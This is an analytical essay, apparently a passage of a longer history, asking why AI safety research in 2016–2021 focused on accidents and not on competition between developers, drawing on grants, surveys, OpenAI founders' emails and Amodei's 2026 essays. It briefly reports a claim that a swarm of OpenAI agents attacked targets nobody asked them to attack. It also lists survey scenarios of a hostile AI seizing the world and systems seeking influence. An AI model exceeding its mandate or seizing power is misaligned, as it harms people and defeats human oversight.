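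The grant was unusually large because Open Philanthropy thought that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. It saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best combined top researchers with an explicit aim of building such AI. In its published reasons, it did not discuss whether strengthening one of them might intensify the competition between them. This is a striking omission for a $30 million grant, although OpenAI had other funders and would very likely have existed anyway. Open Philanthropy also disclosed close ties between the people involved. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister and lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

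### Was the smaller share a mistake?

Open Philanthropy gave a reason for caution about governance that had little to do with how anyone defined safety. Muehlhauser wrote that it was often unclear whether achieving a particular policy goal would make the future better or worse. For example, tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or they might favour development in states with lower safety standards. He called this problem "sign uncertainty" and had met it more often in governance than in grants for technical alignment work.

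He illustrated the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. The second has the same chance of success, but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 40 − 20 = 20 units, so each unit costs $50,000, twice as much as with the first grant.

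The argument supports spending less on trying to change incentives until someone knows which changes would help, and more on finding out. Muehlhauser listed among his priorities research into which goals were worth pursuing. He said annual spending depended heavily on staff time and on which opportunities turned up. A low total in a given year could therefore reflect a shortage of people to fund.

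Open Philanthropy's caution about regulation may have steered money away from one of the more direct remedies. When it launched CSET, it worried that heavy regulation of AI could be premature and harmful, and it listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might draw regulators' attention too early. Yet Askell and colleagues credit regulation, among other things, with stopping drug companies from cutting too many corners. A critic can fairly say that a funder with this worry was unlikely to pay for much work on binding rules for developers. Open Philanthropy can answer that nobody in 2019 knew what good rules would require.

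Muehlhauser found some work on competition helpful, including pieces by Danzig, Paul Scharre and Jack Clark on managing AI competition to reduce the risk of catastrophic accidents, and studies of mechanisms for cooperation. In his stated priorities, however, he mentions competition only between great powers.

Companies feature more prominently in later statements. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen wrote that companies have "comparatively weak commercial incentives" to invest in AI safety, and that safety often gets far less attention as they race to build more powerful models. They presented these weak incentives as a reason for philanthropy to step in. They also said that Open Philanthropy had expected intense economic and military competition over advanced AI. They published this recollection after the competition had become obvious, so it is weaker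 evidence of what the funder believed in 2016 than its grant decisions at the time.

Their argument does show why a technical grant can be a response to bad incentives. It can pay for research on the low-cost safety methods Christiano wanted, but it doesn't give companies a reason to delay a launch for testing.

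## Did the focus on accidents cause the gap?

More people worked on the design of AI systems than on competition between the companies that build them. One of several possible explanations is the diversion claim, which is that more people would have worked on incentives between 2016 and 2021 if the field had had the same people, money and employers but had not focused on accidents.

The focus on accidents explains the gap only if many researchers could have worked on either accidents or competition. A specialist in reward hacking with no interest in economics would not have written about antitrust law under any definition of safety, and Dafoe wrote about AI races regardless of the definition.

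The focus on accidents is also older than *Concrete Problems*, so a test that starts in June 2016 can miss part of its effect. In the best-known scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a single AI system with hostile goals takes over the world. *Concrete Problems* then made the focus on accidents popular among machine learning researchers.

### How a definition of safety could redirect people

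Students who want to write a safety paper will look at what other safety papers are about. *Concrete Problems* gave them five topics with suggested experiments, and none was about developers. In discussing side effects, Amodei and colleagues say that people really care about avoiding "negative externalities", the economist's term for harm to people outside a transaction. They apply the term to a robot, where an economist might apply it to the company that sells the robot half-tested. Their suggestions are to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings or to have it work out what the people nearby want. A reader could learn the concept from the paper without thinking to apply it to an employer.

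A focus on accidents could also affect whom organisations recruit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people worried about misuse looked for lessons from fields such as biotechnology, while people worried about accidents looked to machine learning scientists and engineers. An institute that hires engineers will probably take on the engineering problems they suggest, which will attract more engineers. This is the most specific account of how the focus on accidents might have diverted attention from incentives, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe name no institute where it happened.

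Newcomers had *Concrete Problems* as a guide to accidents from 2016, but they had no comparable guide to incentives until Dafoe published his agenda in 2018. This could mean that the focus on accidents drew researchers away from incentives or, more simply, that nobody had yet written a good introduction to incentives.

### What happened after 2016

Governance work grew after *Concrete Problems* appeared, which suggests that the paper did not draw many people away from the field. GovAI, CSET and most of Open Philanthropy's governance grants date from 2017 or later. Strategy's share of AI safety spending halved between 2014 and 2016, but most of that fall came in 2015, before the paper was published.

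This evidence counts against the paper having had a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Governance might have grown faster without the focus on accidents, and a critic who dates that focus from Bostrom's book can also blame it for the decline in 2015.

Social scientists make a better comparison because they did not take their research questions from machine learning papers and never adopted the accident lens. If they were also slow to take up AI, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained in 2019, something other than the lens must have kept the subject small. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that more demand for social scientists would achieve little without more supply. A critic can answer that the lens kept AI organisations from asking for social scientists, who would have come sooner if asked.

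Hendrycks and colleagues looked beyond accidents in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and named competitive pressure as a source of hazards, but they posed no research problem about races. One would expect this if researchers' training and readership determined which problems they posed.

Critch and Krueger came from organisations that studied how to align a single system, and went on to write about races in ARCHES. They are a counterexample to any strong version of the claim that the focus on accidents diverted researchers from studying incentives. But they may be unusual, and researchers who were diverted would be harder to find because they would have left no paper on incentives.

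### What researchers believed

The lens might have worked by changing what researchers thought was dangerous. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, questioned 135 researchers, most of them at leading safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

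- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly takes over the world.
- Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people lose some of their influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

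The median probability for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, except for "other scenarios", which had a median of 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed widely, and 96 per cent gave at least one scenario a probability of 10 per cent or less. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6.

By 2020, these researchers did not firmly believe that AI risk was mainly a matter of accidents. The first three scenarios involve systems that do not do what people want, which is close to accident risk. The median respondent gave them a combined probability of 50 per cent, so a typical respondent thought other causes were about as likely. Since entering the field, 69 per cent had also lowered their estimate for the hostile superintelligence scenario.

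Clarke and colleagues noted that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents did not consider it more likely. This is the kind of mismatch critics allege. But almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and researchers may simply have needed time to catch up.

The survey is weaker evidence about competition itself, because none of its five scenarios was a race between companies, though a race could contribute to all of them. The sample also mixed technical and governance researchers, the scenarios overlapped, and Clarke and colleagues told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

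Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, a group with fewer ties to the safety community. Respondents placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. Strong majorities wanted safety research prioritised and wanted research institutions to check work for possible harms before publication.

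The focus on accidents could have diverted researchers from governance only if some were interested in it, and this survey suggests that some were. But saying in a survey that institutions should review papers takes far less commitment than leaving machine learning for political science. The results do not show how many respondents had considered such a move, or whether anyone's definition of safety discouraged them from it.

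### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Private messages are better evidence of what people knew. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them along with others that OpenAI released.

Competition was part of the plan for OpenAI from the start, before *Concrete Problems* was published. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that researchers' pay not depend on what they built, to reduce conflicts of interest. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger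 humanity.

The founders also discussed the central argument of the race models. In January 2016, Musk forwarded a warning that making AI research public could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher, replied that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI and AI could improve very suddenly. He expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building AI, but thought openness was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment.

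John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, was peripherally involved in these conversations. On the day it launched, six months before the paper came out, Musk wrote to OpenAI's first staff, including Schulman, that rival organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". The paper doesn't discuss rivalry between developers, but that can't be because all six authors were unaware of it.

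Awareness of the race mostly made OpenAI's founders hurry. In February 2016, Musk wanted to give the company a high sense of urgency and wrote that without the best people it would be "whipped by Deepmind". In July 2017, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, including the best results in the field every year, an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

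Greg Brockman, another co-founder, argued the opposite in January 2018, a few months before the Charter. He wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and that it didn't matter who won if everyone died. He put these remarks under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so he saw a competitive advantage in being known for restraint. In the same message, he proposed that OpenAI grow from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. His plans for the software team covered algorithms, public demonstrations and safety. He wanted OpenAI to advise governments, but did not list policy researchers among the staff it needed.

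In a September 2017 email, during talks about turning OpenAI into a company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They said this was why they had not pressed the question of who would control AGI. They recognised the problem late, but they did not need a paper on deployment incentives to see it.

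Technical safety staff took part in at least one commercial decision. In January 2018, Altman reported that some of the safety team had many concerns about a plan to raise money through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Ten days later, Musk refused to support the plan, and Brockman replied that the founders' thinking had been moving in that direction. Musk said the sale would make OpenAI lose credibility, so it is unclear how much the safety team's concerns affected the decision. Still, these researchers had worked on an incentive problem without publishing anything about it.

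Pay also helps explain why so few people worked on competition. The day after OpenAI launched, it raised its founding researchers' salaries by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked them to ignore offers from rivals. In 2016, most members of Dafoe's group at Yale worked for little or no pay. Few people could have chosen freely between those jobs, but those who could had a strong financial reason to choose machine learning, however they defined safety.

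These emails are evidence of what the founders believed, but their claims about rivals may be wrong. Brockman wrote, for instance, that DeepMind's chief executive had created the Partnership on AI to "steal OpenAI's thunder". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024), the former DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas called most of the claims about DeepMind in the emails "absolute rubbish".

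The parties to the lawsuit also chose what to release and emphasise. In November 2015, Musk objected that a mixture of salary and stock from Altman's investment firm "muddies the alignment of incentives". OpenAI's summary of the email omits that sentence but quotes the ones before and after it. More documents emerged at the trial in 2026, where exhibits came out piece by piece, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The emails collected up to March 2018 include no instruction to a researcher to avoid writing about races. But the dispute was about OpenAI's structure, so neither side had much reason to produce such an instruction if it existed.

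### Why safety researchers avoided the idea of slowing down

Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives the fullest retrospective account. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that people worried about extinction from AI had historically dismissed or ignored the option of actively slowing its progress. She had spent months asking people why, and listed their reasons and her guesses about their motives.

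Many of the reasons concerned competition. People feared that restraint would hold back the most careful companies, or the United States, and let someone more reckless win. They thought worldwide coordination was hopeless. They also saw AI developers as friends whose goodwill would help safety, and did not want to betray them. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who expected an attempt to slow research through regulation to fail and turn AI researchers against the safety community. Others found the work fascinating, disliked conflict, or associated the idea with sabotage. Grace agreed with another writer that the subject had been nearly taboo.

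None of the reasons Grace lists is that slowing AI falls outside the definition of safety. If the focus on accidents had been a major obstacle, someone would probably have mentioned it, though people don't always notice their own assumptions. Grace comes closest when she complains that the community greeted enormous difficulties in technical alignment with enthusiasm but treated the difficulty of coordination as a reason to give up. People who saw AI risk as a design problem might well react that way, but so might people who were more skilled at mathematics than at politics.

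Grace doubted that the race was as hopeless as people assumed, and used a small game to explain why. Each of two players has 10 units of wealth, and building a powerful AI costs 1 unit. If only one player builds, it takes the other's wealth. Any building also carries a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys everything. A player can then expect these payoffs:

| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
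|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 | −6 |
| Wait | 0 | −10 |

Each player's best choice depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. If the rival waits, building is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is better than waiting only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and waiting is worth −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent. A player should therefore always build below 45 per cent and never build above 90 per cent. Between those thresholds, each player should do whatever it expects the other to do, so both can safely wait if each trusts the other to wait. The payoffs are invented, as Grace says, and real thresholds would be different.

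She also made a spreadsheet model in which a rival puts all its effort into speed. In one example, an unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first. Doing so is still the player's best choice, because half the benefit of the player's safety work reaches the rival.

These calculations are simple, and Grace thought in 2022 that they contradicted most people's intuitions about racing. So doubt that anything could be done may have discouraged people from doing the analysis that would have shown whether they were right. This supports the critics' view that too few people worked on incentives, but it doesn't suggest that the focus on accidents was the cause.

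Some replies defended the earlier priorities with arguments that someone who fully understood competition could accept. Rohin Shah objected that a slowdown could make a later takeover by a misaligned AI easier, partly because computing power would keep improving in the meantime. Another reader thought that safety depended more on good ideas and people to carry them out than on the choice between safety and speed, though he thought companies could show more restraint without cancelling launches.

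Grace's testimony has limits, as she acknowledges. She knew one part of a large community, and thought the conversation might have been different in Washington or elsewhere in Berkeley. Her subject, slowing AI, is also narrower than incentives in general. She acknowledged that people were already thinking seriously about coordinating to slow AI at a later stage, such as deployment. She also wrote a year after the period ended, when opinion was changing fast. One reader later recalled that slowing AI became a much more common goal around when her essay appeared. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay, so it is hard to tell what changed people's minds.

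### What the 2016 authors did later

At least four of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* later wrote about competition. Christiano required alignment methods to be competitive, and Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote *Unsolved Problems*. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has written about competition the most and the most recently.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". He called on companies to improve their models more slowly, and proposed independent evaluators inside each company and coordination, first between companies in democratic countries and then between governments. His plan treats competitive pressure, which his 2016 paper left out, as a central problem.

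Amodei attributes this change to two new reasons for concern, rather than to an earlier mistake: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither had happened by 2021. He says that slowing AI "made little sense" even in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

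That argument would excuse researchers for not campaigning for a slowdown in 2016. It is a weaker excuse for not studying competition, since Dafoe and Askell could analyse incentives without a powerful model to experiment on. Norms and institutions also take years to build. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 for starting this work at a time of relative calm, so that people would not have to argue about procedure during a crisis.

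In November, Amodei (2026) described the 2016 paper in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as an early attempt to understand and address AI's risks. He recalled concluding that those risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. That conclusion led to his idea of a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company makes its rivals compete on safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

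This theory about deployment incentives comes from Amodei, the first-named author of the paper that set out the accident agenda. But the paper contains little trace of it, and he was recalling the period a decade later, when the theory also justified his company's existence. His 2016 interview with Conn, in which he defended specialisation, is better evidence of what he thought then.

Amodei's present position makes his motives harder to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares publicly. A limit on every company's speed may therefore suit Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead the race on safety, and so induces others to race on both. Amodei denies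 that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

Motives aside, later views are weak evidence of earlier neglect. A researcher who talks about competition in 2026 may have ignored it in 2016, discussed it privately all along, or left it to colleagues until it became urgent, and would write much the same thing now in each case. Public statements in 2026 also come from people who stayed prominent, several of whom run or have founded AI companies. Researchers who wanted to study incentives in 2017 and gave up would be the best source on whether the focus on accidents drew people away from that work, but they are the least likely to have published an account of it.

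### Which explanations fit the evidence

Of the possible explanations for the gap, doubt that anything could be done has the best support. Altman expressed this doubt privately in 2015, Christiano's case for competitive methods assumed that regulation would be hard to enforce, and Grace heard versions of it repeatedly. People with different interests voiced it, in private and in public, both before and after *Concrete Problems*.

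Researchers' training also explains a lot of the gap. It explains why *Unsolved Problems*, though written with competition in mind, turned to machine learning experiments. A shortage of social scientists who knew about AI explains much of the rest. The work of Han's group shows that computer scientists could study races, so training influenced what researchers studied but did not prevent them from studying competition.

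The effect of researchers' training is hard to separate from the effect of what they could publish, because machine learning conferences reward the experiments that machine learning researchers know how to run. OpenAI offers a partial test. Brockman wrote in 2018 that it did not encourage paper writing, so conference reviewers should have had less influence there, and some of its staff did publish on competition. But the training explanation would predict this too, because those who published were policy staff.

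Funders' preferences explain the gap better in the early years than in the later ones. Money for governance was scarce until 2019 and then plentiful, yet few papers on races between companies followed. Much of the new money went to national security, and Open Philanthropy said it worried that it couldn't tell which policies would help.

The evidence on employers' influence is mixed. OpenAI let Askell and her colleagues publish a general account of why companies cut corners, while its founders discussed their own race with DeepMind only in private. An employer's interests would explain that difference, but so would ordinary company confidentiality. The influence of employers is also hard to separate from the friendships Grace describes and from the fear that talking about a race would encourage one, since all three would keep the same people quiet about the same companies.

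The focus on accidents probably had some effect on what students read and whom institutes hired, but no named person has said that it turned them away from work on incentives, and social scientists who never adopted it were also slow to take up the subject. Researchers may instead have adopted the focus because they already knew how to study accidents, in which case they would have chosen much the same work without it. Amodei, for example, wanted problems he could test on real systems, and accidents gave him some. Rejected grant applications, or interviews with people who entered the field between 2016 and 2018 and considered working on both accidents and incentives, could show whether this happened.
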